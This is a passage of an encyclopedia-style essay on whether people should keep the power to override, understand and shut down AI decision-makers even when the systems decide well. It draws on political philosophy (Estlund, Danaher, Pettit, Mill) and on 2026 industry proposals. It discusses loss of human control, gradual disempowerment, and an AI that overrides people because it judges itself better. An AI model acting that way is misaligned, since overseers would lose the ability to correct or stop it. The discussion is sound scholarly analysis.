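# Keeping a human say over AI decision-makers: override, transparency and the power to shut systems down

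## What does it mean for people to keep a say over AI decision-makers?

Human control over AI decision-making, a topic in political philosophy and AI safety, concerns how far people can change, overrule or stop the AI systems that make decisions for them, and whether people should keep that power even when the systems decide well. An AI decision-maker is an AI system whose output settles a decision that binds people, either by law or because nobody in practice departs from it. For example, if a bank clerk always follows a credit-scoring program, the program is the decision-maker, even if the clerk signs the letter. Much of the writing on AI and control deals with systems that go wrong, so the claim that people must keep a say over systems that decide well needs a separate defence.

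Imagine a city that lets an AI system allocate its public housing. The system does the job better than the officials did. Families wait less, flats stand empty for fewer weeks, and bribery stops because officials no longer decide who gets a flat. But nobody can change the system's decisions. The council has no procedure for reversing them, the housing officers have left, and no vote or petition can change the rules the system uses to rank applicants.

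The residents still have good housing, by assumption, but an applicant whom the system turns down can no longer put her case to someone who could decide otherwise. The residents together can no longer change the ranking if they come to care more about keeping neighbours together than about short waits. They also have no protection if the system gets worse. When a housing officer made the decisions, the officer answered to a manager, the manager to the council and the council to the voters, and at each step some person could refuse. That gave residents some say together, even though a sceptic could rightly point out that an ordinary tenant alone could no more overrule a housing officer than a computer.

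A real case from the Netherlands resembles that of the imagined city, except that the results were bad. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" benefit applicants. The system discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. The obvious objection to the Dutch system is that its decisions were wrong. That objection doesn't apply to the imagined city, so the dispute there is about what other objections remain.

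### Five forms of human say

People can hold more or less of a say. From strongest to weakest, the main forms are these:

1. People decide, with AI advice. A housing officer reads the system's ranking and then allocates the flat herself.
2. People approve each decision. The system proposes an allocation, and nothing takes effect until an officer signs.
3. People can override single decisions. An override is a person's power to change or cancel a particular decision of an AI system. The system keeps running, and its other decisions stand.
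4. People set the aims. The council lays down what the system should pursue (need first, say, then time on the list) and leaves every allocation to it.
5. People can only shut the system down. Shutdown means stopping a system from running at all, as opposed to correcting one of its decisions. "Kill switch", "off switch" and "pulling the plug" name the means of doing this.

Approval and override differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If an officer with a power of approval doesn't act, every allocation is held up, whereas with a power of override every allocation goes through. Both count as human oversight, meaning arrangements by which people watch an AI system and can step in. Policy has long favoured such arrangements. A contributor to *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, noted in 2021 that governments wanted to "keep a human in the loop", particularly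 in criminal justice and weapons.

The list's order is open to challenge because it ranks how close people are to the individual decision, which isn't quite the same as how much they influence the whole. A council that sets the aims, and can reset them, influences every allocation, while an officer who overrides three cases a week affects only those three. Chin and colleagues similarly observe that a delivery company reliably gets its parcels delivered without telling its drivers how to handle the truck. However, setting the aims works only to the extent that the system has alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want or value, whereas an officer who decides for herself depends on alignment much less.

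The power to choose among the five forms ranks above all of them. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for beneficial AI, include a principle on human control that says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it hard to say what would violate it, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He read it as allowing machines to decide a great deal, provided people have chosen which decisions to delegate. For example, nobody needs to choose where a walking robot puts each foot. The boundary is less clear for open-ended tasks. Greene asked how one can "delegate anything without delegating everything", because the person giving the task leaves so many assumptions unspoken, such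 as not breaking the law or spending all the money. Greene's reading also doesn't address whether people can revisit their choice later. The residents of the imagined city may well have voted for the handover, but they have no way to vote again.

### Formal and effective control

Any of the five forms can exist on paper but not in practice. Formal control is the right to override or shut down a system. Effective control is the practical ability to do so in time and without unacceptable disruption or expense. For example, a council that may reverse any allocation but employs only two officers to read four thousand a month has formal control but very little effective control.

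A marketing failure in Korea shows how little control people can have even when they must approve a campaign. Chin and colleagues, citing press reports, describe how Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler with a "Tank Day" in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many Koreans read the slogan as mockery of the democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken the campaign through four stages of approval. Some of them reportedly signed without opening the attachments, none raised the historical problem, and someone added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

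*Reframing AI Loss of Control* helps explain what would make the approval real, because it starts by defining control, a step it says most writing on AI skips. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not "a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Four conditions follow from this definition. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in their surroundings, which the paper calls "requisite variety", after a law that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in 1956. Finally, the parts of the arrangement must pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole.

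The paper also expresses this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), of a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it, where "system" covers staff and procedures as well as machines. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. Someone is in control of *g* if they have a system available for which the function returns "yes". Because the answer depends on *g*, a city can be in control of one goal and not of another, even if one forms part of the other. The imagined city has a system for "house people according to need" but none for "reconsider this refusal".

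This definition bases control on getting what one wants, and the framework explicitly does not require people to have direct control over AI systems. The residents in the housing case want good housing and get it, but two parts of the definition still support their complaint. One is that people must be able to reset the goal, which the residents can't do. The other excludes foregone conclusions, meaning anything that would happen whatever people did. The paper's example is the sunrise, which humanity may want every day but does not control. If good housing arrives no matter what the residents think or do, it seems to fall under the same exclusion.

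The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard and still fail because someone has configured it never to run at full strength. Similarly, officials may have the right, staff and time to override an AI system and never do it. The paper notes that people who are formally "in the loop" often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under time pressure or when their authority to intervene is unclear. Effective control therefore requires some readiness to act as well as the means, and that readiness is hard to measure. If a city's officers have not reversed an allocation in three years, the reason may be that the system works very well or that they have stopped reviewing its decisions.

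Who holds control matters as much as how much of it there is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and states, and humanity. One can gain control while another loses it. A mayor who quietly sets the housing system's aims may have more control than any previous mayor, while the tenants have less. Everyone can also lose control together, and the paper gives dependence on a few suppliers as an example. By late 2025, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) held an estimated 88% of the business market for access to language models through programming interfaces, so one supplier's failure could disrupt many organisations at once. Humanity as a whole has no central authority and no designed control loop, so nobody holds the override. Losses at that scale can accumulate from many local, often sensible delegations, a process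 known as gradual disempowerment.

### The argument in four premises

The case for keeping a say over AI decision-makers, including good ones, rests on four premises.

1. Good results do not by themselves confer a right to rule. A system that allocates housing well has shown that it is good at allocating housing, and something more has to explain why its decisions bind people who never agreed to them and cannot change them.
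2. Reliance can remove the ability to take decisions back. People may keep the right to decide while they lose the skills, staff and institutions that they would need to use it.
3. People need transparency to know when to step in. Transparency is people's ability to find out that a system is deciding, by what aims and rules, for what reasons, and with what results.
4. Shutdown is the last resort if all else fails. When people can neither correct single decisions nor change the aims, stopping the system is the only say they have left.

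If all four hold, people should keep effective control over AI decision-makers and the transparency they need to use that control, and they should secure both before they depend on the systems.

Only the first premise is a moral claim, and some people who worry a great deal about AI reject it or come close. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people are "OK" with machines deciding as long as the decisions are those that people would make themselves with enough intelligence, data and time. On his view, people want to intervene only when the machine's decisions diverge from that standard. Someone who agrees with him can still want an override to guard against mistakes, but the need for it shrinks as the record of good decisions grows, and after thirty good years a city might reasonably give it up. If good results don't confer a right to rule, that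 record doesn't settle whether the city should do so. Yampolskiy added that finding the cases of divergence is the unsolved problem of alignment, which is a reason to take the premise about transparency seriously even if one shares his view of the first.

Chin and colleagues use the payments company Klarna as a small example of reliance on AI. Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. The company slowed its hiring and its headcount shrank. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna's managers had always had the right to reverse course, and they were able to do so, presumably because people with the necessary skills were still looking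 for work. A city would find it harder to return to human housing officers if the last of them had left ten years earlier.

That example also exposes a tension in the argument. Reliance on AI makes a last resort necessary, but it also makes that last resort hard to use. The imagined city can switch its system off at any time, but then nobody will allocate housing until the city has hired and trained people to do it. The premise about shutdown therefore holds only if people do not already rely completely on the system.

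### Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960

Both the off switch and the doubts about it are nearly as old as the computer. In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. One reason was that it might think more intelligently than they do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought that the species would feel greatly humbled. Turing made the remark in passing, among what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, so it offers little as a theory of control. But it does distinguish whether people could stop a machine from whether being able to stop it would preserve their standing, two questions that later writers often treated as one. He also saw a limit to controlling machines by setting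 their aims. A machine does what people order it to do, he said, but they need not understand what their orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose "effective control" of a machine that acts faster than they can understand it, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. He rejected the popular belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may need far longer to understand it than the machine needs to act. Their criticism then comes too late to prevent harm, just as a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by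 reacting too slowly.

Wiener also made a point about information, which better supports the premise on transparency. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signal about his body's position. Wiener compared him to people who can turn a machine off but do not know when they should. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have stopped production on any day of those six months, so speed had little to do with the loss.

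Wiener argued that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. On this view, alignment is a substitute for override, because the less people can intervene, the more depends on getting the machine's aims right at the start. If people must keep a say even over well-aligned systems, then alignment can never fully replace the ability to override them.

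### Why the question is practical in 2026

Turing thought the prospect of a machine that might outthink people was remote, but "not astronomically remote". By 2026, ordinary business pressures encourage people to hand decisions over to AI. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published as its author's own view, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows such a firm down, its owners have a powerful incentive to stop being involved. Leaders of the AI companies now say in public that this must not go too far. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.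 His company followed in November with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. US legislators have also proposed laws on shutting AI systems down. The Tribune's report notes, however, that the leading companies kept releasing more capable models after their own calls to slow down. Altman's formula in early November was that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". This doesn't specify how much control people should keep, and would fit a city whose officers approve every allocation as well as one whose officers have only an off switch.

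## If AI governed well, why would people still need a say?

Philosophers offer four reasons why the imagined city's residents would still need a say even if its housing system made good decisions and continued to do so. People disagree about what governing well means, and they change their minds. Being good at making decisions doesn't give anyone the right to make them. People are at the mercy of a power that nobody can check, even when it treats them kindly. Finally, running their own affairs may be good for people whatever the results. Writers often fail to separate these reasons, though only some of them would stop applying if the machine were good enough.

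### No agreed measure of good government

Imagine that the city's residents fall into three equal groups. The first thinks flats should go first to people in greatest need, then to those who have waited longest, then to those with family nearby. The second puts waiting time first, then family ties, then need. The third puts family ties first, then need, then waiting time. Two thirds of the residents prefer need to waiting time, two thirds prefer waiting time to family ties, and two thirds prefer family ties to need. Whichever criterion the system puts first, there is another that two thirds of the residents prefer to it.

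The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions that look mild. One of them is that no single person's ranking always wins. So the system could have perfect information about every resident's wishes and still have to favour some over others.

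Political questions may still have right answers even though people disagree about them. David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, thinks almost everybody believes they do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he gives the minimal claim that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, whatever anyone thinks. The argument from disagreement therefore has to be more modest. There may be a best way to allocate flats, but the residents share no test that would show the system has found it. Technical skill doesn't settle the matter either. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published as Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), Estlund pointed out that political questions are moral as well as empirical, so his "morally wise mother" might perform better overall than the economists.

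The best objection is that an AI system could follow people's values far more closely than elections do. It could survey every resident every week, track whose views had changed, and work out which trade-offs each person would accept. A council learns what voters want every few years, from which party they vote for. Anyone who defends elections as a way of measuring preferences should probably concede this.

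But measuring preferences more finely doesn't break the cycle among the three groups. The system's decisions also shape the preferences it measures. After twenty years of allocation by need alone, residents may have stopped caring about living near relatives because hardly anyone does any more, and they would say in a weekly survey that they are content. Human councils shape preferences too, but an opposition candidate can campaign for the alternative that lost. A system that did change course whenever the residents changed their minds would be giving them a say, because they would have the power to set its aims. The objection therefore counts against human officers who insist on deciding each case, but it does little to weaken the residents' claim to choose the ranking rules and to choose them again later.

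### Being right and being in charge

Even if the residents agreed on a measure of good government and the system met it, the system might still lack legitimacy, which is what gives a ruler or procedure the right to make binding decisions.

The opposite view goes back to Plato, and at first sight it is hard to fault. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), reconstructs it from Estlund's work in three premises:

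1. Some political outcomes are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how people reached the decision.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes those are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority.

Estlund coined the term epistocracy for rule by those who know best. He grants, at least for argument's sake, that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the leap from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that superior knowledge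 alone can provide it.

Estlund holds that only some people's objections can block a government. People who think that their own race should rule will reject equality before the law, but he calls their point of view disqualified, and their rejection carries no moral weight. A point of view can still qualify if it is mistaken. Estlund argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheist would then be wrong, but she would be neither crazy nor vicious, and the state would owe her a justification that she can accept. A housing applicant who doubts that the system makes the best decisions is in much the same position.

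If equal treatment were all that mattered, a city could make its decisions by tossing coins. A coin toss gives every voter the same influence (none) and is much cheaper than an election. Estlund concludes that democracy's authority must also depend on some tendency to get things right, and he compares it to a jury's authority. A jailer who privately thinks the jury erred still may not release a properly convicted prisoner, partly because trials are a fairly good way of finding out who is guilty. A verdict by coin toss wouldn't impose that duty. Estlund holds that democratic laws likewise bind even when they are mistaken, because democracy is the best at finding right answers of all the procedures that every qualified point of view can accept.

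That theory is less hostile to AI rule than it looks, because it depends entirely on what qualified people can accept. In an earlier paper, *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund recalls that Aristotle preferred many rulers to one because even the wisest person decides better after deliberating with the next wisest. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing and lose much. He thought such a person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for the others to claim authority over him. No human ruler plausibly fits the exception, but a capable enough AI system might.

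An AI system's long public record of governing well might also be harder to doubt reasonably than the wisdom of a pope or a professor. If nobody could sanely deny that the system governs better, Estlund's own standard would seem to select it as the best procedure that everyone can accept. He also thinks an authority can bind people who never consented to it if refusing would have been wrong. He uses this to support democracy, but somebody could try the same argument for an AI that governs well.

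A democrat might answer with Estlund's criticism of John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people to rule wisely, but replies that the educated as a group may also have biases, of race or class for example, that cancel the benefit. Similarly, a resident can accept every published figure about the housing system and still reasonably suspect that its training has given it a slant that the figures don't capture. The argument from legitimacy therefore applies to AI for as long as people can reasonably doubt the measure of its success, which brings back the disagreement about measures.

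Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement, since some reasonable person will object to anything. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), replies that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable, though he agrees that greater expertise doesn't necessarily warrant greater authority.

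Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, or rule by the competent, accepts that competence doesn't give anyone a claim to power. In an extract at Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he notes that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, may not impose a diet on him. He rests his case on something closer to an "anti-authority" principle, that incompetence removes a claim to power. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* summarises his view as being that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote, because universal suffrage is more unjust than epistocracy.

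In the city's case, this is a better argument for AI rule than the argument from expertise. A family that lost a flat because an officer insisted on deciding, and decided worse than the machine would have, has a real complaint. But Brennan's principle only gives grounds for removing a bad ruler, and doesn't establish who should rule instead. It is also strongest against overrides of single cases, where one family's gain is another's loss, and hardly counts against an applicant's right to hear reasons.

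The American philosopher Richard Arneson holds that legitimacy depends only on results. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) and related papers, he argues that a vote, unlike the freedom to run one's own life, is a share of power over other people. In his view, nobody has a basic right to such power, and holding it must be justified by the good it does. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it protects people's rights and interests better than the available alternatives. By his reasoning, an AI system that protected them even better would be preferable to democracy.

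Danaher doubted that any pure instrumentalists existed, but Arneson comes very close. Danaher argues against the view with the example of a court that gets more accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly. If only the accuracy of verdicts counted, the cruelty might be justified. An instrumentalist can reply that the witnesses' suffering is a result too, and Danaher concedes that the line between procedure and outcome is fuzzy. He prefers a mixed view that counts both. Arneson can likewise count the fact that the housing applicant was ignored as one of the system's bad results. He and his critics would then disagree mostly about how much weight it deserves.

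### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Estlund was writing about people who know best. Danaher saw that citizens might defer to computer systems for the same reason, with the same effect on legitimacy. He calls the result algocracy, a system in which algorithms collect and sort the information that public decisions depend on, and so structure and limit people's part in those decisions.

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
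2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Therefore such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's argument doesn't depend on whether the decisions are good, so the threat it describes remains even if they are excellent. He supports the first premise by appealing to the moral equality of citizens. Suppose a system picks out likely tax evaders. He argues that it isn't enough to tell people what the system does and that it is accurate. If the state is going to coerce them as equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the system relies on, though they don't need to follow every line of code.

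Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon's warehouses in the early 2010s. People had always shelved similar items together, but Amazon's software put each item wherever there was room, recorded its location and plotted a route for the worker who had to fetch it. This saved space and time, and everybody could see why it was done, but no worker could find anything without the software. Danaher expects public administration to go the same way, beginning with systems that officials can follow and ending with layers of systems that they can't. Secrecy and the complexity of machine learning both contribute to this opacity.

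Bartek Chomanski (2022), replying in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, thinks the first premise is too strong. In his view, a lack of understanding and informed participation is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other considerations may outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so.

His weaker premise still has some force, as he shows with a story about a city that must consult the public before changing a law. The city invites everyone but holds the meeting at a place that people can reach only by helicopter, so the poor can't come. A system that people could understand only after expensive training is open to the public in the same unhelpful sense. Most voters have little reason to pay for that training, because one vote rarely changes anything and most of them will never encounter,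 for example, a system that assesses the risk of child abuse. The people who do encounter it are often those least able to afford the training.

Chomanski nevertheless finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms. He imagines a queen who judges cases by weighing the evidence rationally and explains her verdicts clearly and truthfully, and then a more realistic queen, whose thinking is also influenced by factors unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Comparing an opaque machine with the first queen means comparing it with a judge who doesn't exist. This seems right, and it weakens any argument that assumes human officials' reasoning is transparent, but it doesn't answer the further complaint that nobody can dismiss the machine.

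*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a paper from the philosophy department at the London School of Economics, poses a more fundamental challenge to *The Threat of Algocracy*. It accepts that opacity can remove legitimacy, but only through what follows from it. Officials who hide their reasons violate duties they owe the public and rights the public holds against them. An algorithm doesn't seem able to owe anybody a duty in the relevant sense. If it can't, then an opaque algorithm violates none, and the standards for human governments apply to it with less force. The paper concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

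One possible reply is that the duties stay with people. A council that owes applicants reasons still owes them after it buys software, just as it would if it hired a consultant who refused to talk. That answers the challenge wherever a public body is still responsible for the system. In the imagined city no such body is left, and the most one can say is that the council was wrong to hand over a power that nobody could answer for afterwards. Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to decide whether this makes the system's decisions illegitimate today or only makes the original handover wrong.

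### Why Danaher rejects both resistance and accommodation

Danaher considers two responses to algocracy and finds neither satisfactory. One is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling the systems. He thinks this would be difficult, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it, and that it might also be wrong. Software helps understaffed tax offices catch more evaders, and the money pays for public services. Automation may also be fairer. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority who could count on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their biases into code, but if Zarsky is right, a human say may not always help the weak.

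The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to stay involved. Danaher examines four versions.

- **Human review.** European law already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that rested solely on automated processing. But reviewers can't review what nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, ordinary citizens would still depend on experts to explain them, and algocracy would give way to epistocracy.
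- **Enhancing people's minds.** Danaher had himself proposed this in 2013, with drugs or implants in view. He now objects that modest enhancement would bring more people up to the limits of human ability, whereas the systems operate far beyond those limits.
- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could turn cameras and sensors on the authorities. They would collect a great deal of data that way, and no understanding of how the algorithms reach decisions.
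- **A personal AI partner.** Everyone could have an assistant to explain the other systems. The assistant's makers would then be the new experts, and the user might simply defer to it. Danaher points to the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. Actually merging people with machines he regards as speculative, and he suspects that it might do away with the individual whose participation was the point.

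He thinks none of these works alone, but two might work together. The law could restrict governments to systems that the most capable people can understand, and enhancement could then raise everyone to that level. He is not optimistic that the technology will arrive in time.

Danaher thought personal AI assistants could be built in the immediate future, and ten years later millions of people ask them to explain official letters. That makes Chomanski's helicopter considerably cheaper. But people still depend on whoever makes the assistant, and a resident who asks one AI system whether another has treated her fairly has to trust the one she asks.

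### Can a machine be a kindly master?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom around a slave whose master never interferes with him, perhaps because the master is kind or because the slave is good at pleasing him. Pettit thinks this slave is obviously still unfree, so freedom must mean more than not being interfered with. The slave can act only with his master's permission, which could end tomorrow. Pettit calls this condition domination, being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. Even a kinder master would have this power, so the slave needs a check on it that doesn't depend on the master's goodwill.

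The residents of the city live under something similar, however well it houses them. Estlund, quoted in Landa and Pevnick (2019), makes a related point about permanence. A voter in the minority is subject to the majority in that one decision, while under an epistocracy "some people are formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". Landa and Pevnick warn that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, it doesn't automatically apply to representative democracy. Their warning is fair, since tenants have never ruled the council that houses them, but tenants can vote out a council, which they can't do with the housing system.

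A machine, however, may not be able to dominate anyone. An avalanche can kill a villager, but it doesn't dominate her, because it has no will. Pettit held that only an agent, whether a person or a corporate body, can dominate, and that a system or network can't. If the housing system is more like an avalanche than a master, the residents may be unlucky or badly placed, but they aren't dominated. This objection, like the one about duties, depends on the claim that the wrong requires a wrongdoer.

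Someone usually has power over an AI decision-maker. Somebody wrote the ranking rules, somebody can retrain the model, and whoever can retrain it at will has the power that Pettit describes. Danaher considers the suggestion that the real rulers are the people who program the systems, and says it offers no comfort.

The difficult case is a system that nobody can change. In *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List argue that a company or a court can be an agent if it forms representations of the world, has aims, and acts on those representations to pursue its aims. The test does not require a human body. A fixed formula for ranking applicants would fail it, but an AI system that plans over months, revises its picture of the city and chooses its own means might well pass. So whether a machine can dominate people seems to depend on the machine, and the possibility becomes more worrying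 as systems become more capable.

Even a perfectly aligned system would be open to this complaint if people had no check on it. Someone could object that such a system has no power to interfere at will, because its design rules out turning on the residents. But the kindly master's character may rule that out too, and Pettit doesn't accept character as a safeguard. The machine's design would be different if people could inspect, enforce and correct it, because they would then hold a check and the complaint would disappear. If they can do none of these things, the design protects them in the same way that good character does, though perhaps more reliably.

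### Mill and the good despot

The remaining reason is the effect of self-government on people. Mill spent much of the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) arguing against the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought this was a serious mistake, even assuming the despot was good.

Such a ruler, he pointed out, would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since he would have to be correctly informed about every district and every official at all times. Mill regarded the combination as barely imaginable and went on to imagine it. The whole nation would then consist of one superhumanly active mind and a mentally passive people. They would have no reason to think about public affairs, because thinking would lead to nothing, and he expected their intelligence and their moral concerns to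 shrink to private life. He even judged a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because it does more to sap people's energy. (AI systems have made the all-seeing ruler considerably easier to picture than he was in 1861.)

Mill also considered a despot who allows free discussion. Sooner or later, public opinion will oppose him on something. If he gives way, he stops being a despot and becomes something like a constitutional monarch. If he doesn't, he must either suppress the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it. The same dilemma applies to AI. A system that gives way whenever people firmly disagree leaves them in charge, but if it overrides them because its judgment is better, it is governing against their will, however well aligned it is said to be.

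Mill defends self-government mostly by its effects, though people often read him as arguing that it is good in itself. He praises jury service and local office because they make people think beyond their own interests. An instrumentalist can accept all of this and count people's character among the results. The argument then depends on whether taking part in politics does improve people. Voting every few years may do little for anyone's mind, and running a business, a choir or a family may do more. Mill also thought that having a vote would improve people's motives, but Estlund suggests in *Why Not Epistocracy* that citizens without votes might be just as keen to contribute if their arguments influenced those who decide.

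Henrik Sætra, a Norwegian political scientist, builds on such doubts in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He supposes that AI becomes better than people at forming policy, then considers five objections. They concern people's political nature, participation as a condition of legitimacy, transparency, accountability, and machines' lack of morality. He concludes that none of them defeats AI technocracy, which might even offer better means of participation than people have now. But he says there must be mechanisms for control and backup, and people must decide society's direction and fundamental goals. A defender of rule by AI therefore asks for two of the forms of say that the imagined city lacks. His disagreement with Mill, over how much of government people need to carry out themselves, is much narrower than the word "technocracy" suggests.

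On a purer version of the argument, it matters to people that they decide how they live together, even if doing so improves neither their housing nor their characters. Parents recognise something similar when they let a grown child make a choice that the parents could have made better. It is hard to persuade anyone who doesn't already hold this view, and hard to say how much self-government should count against, for example, a system that would save a thousand lives a year.

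### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

OpenAI, one of the companies building these systems, now argues for human control on partly similar grounds. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call control over the future both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the essay warns that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Altman gave the reason in an accompanying post: "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

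Even an AI system perfectly aligned with what people want might not keep them in control, though they want to stay there. One possible reason is that people can't control a decision by choosing among options they don't understand. A helpful system could simplify the options, but then the way it simplified them would largely determine the choice. On this reading, the essay relies on a premise very close to Danaher's, that people need to understand a decision to take part in it.

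Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They would also require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

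The essay suggests measuring progress with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) raised to the power −1/*n*. A score of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity doesn't measure how well people understand the model. The limits are supposed to be about the point at which people can no longer follow a system, and someone would still have to find out what perplexity that corresponds to.

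The essay gives no number, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh on a company that says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that has begun to publish its perplexity scores. But a limit gives the public very little formal control if its proposers can loosen it and nobody else enforces it. On the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent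 testing and oversight.

Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in 2023, when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for doing this. The 2026 proposal doesn't provide one either.

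### Which reasons would survive proof

Even if someone proved that the AI system governs better than people do, some disagreement about values would remain, because the proof would need a measure of good government and residents may dispute that measure. There would be much less disagreement if the system also responded to changes in what residents want. What remained would support giving them a say over the system's aims, but hardly any say over decisions about individual flats.

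Estlund's argument rests on reasonable doubt about who knows best. It would still hold if only experts could follow the proof that an AI governs well, but probably not if every reasonable person accepted that proof. Danaher's version holds up better, because a system can be provably excellent and still incomprehensible. But he treats participation and understanding as goods to weigh against others, so a large enough improvement in government could outweigh them. Arneson would see nothing to weigh against better government unless having no say made people's lives go worse.

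Domination survives untouched. A proof that the master will always be kind was never an answer to Pettit, and the only way round his argument is to deny that the system, or anyone behind it, is an agent. The argument also asks for less than one might expect. It requires that people can contest the system's decisions and remove it, and they could have both powers while the system makes every decision. (A separate argument values an off switch as insurance against a machine that has misjudged what people want. Proof of good government would reduce that value.)

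Mill's claim about character would be wrong if people under AI rule turned out to be as lively and public-spirited as before, but nobody has the evidence to say whether they would. Such evidence couldn't refute the claim that people should have a say in how they live together, because that claim is not a prediction. For the same reason, it is unlikely to persuade someone who would happily give up that say for a shorter wait for a flat.

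## How could people lose their say without anyone seizing power?

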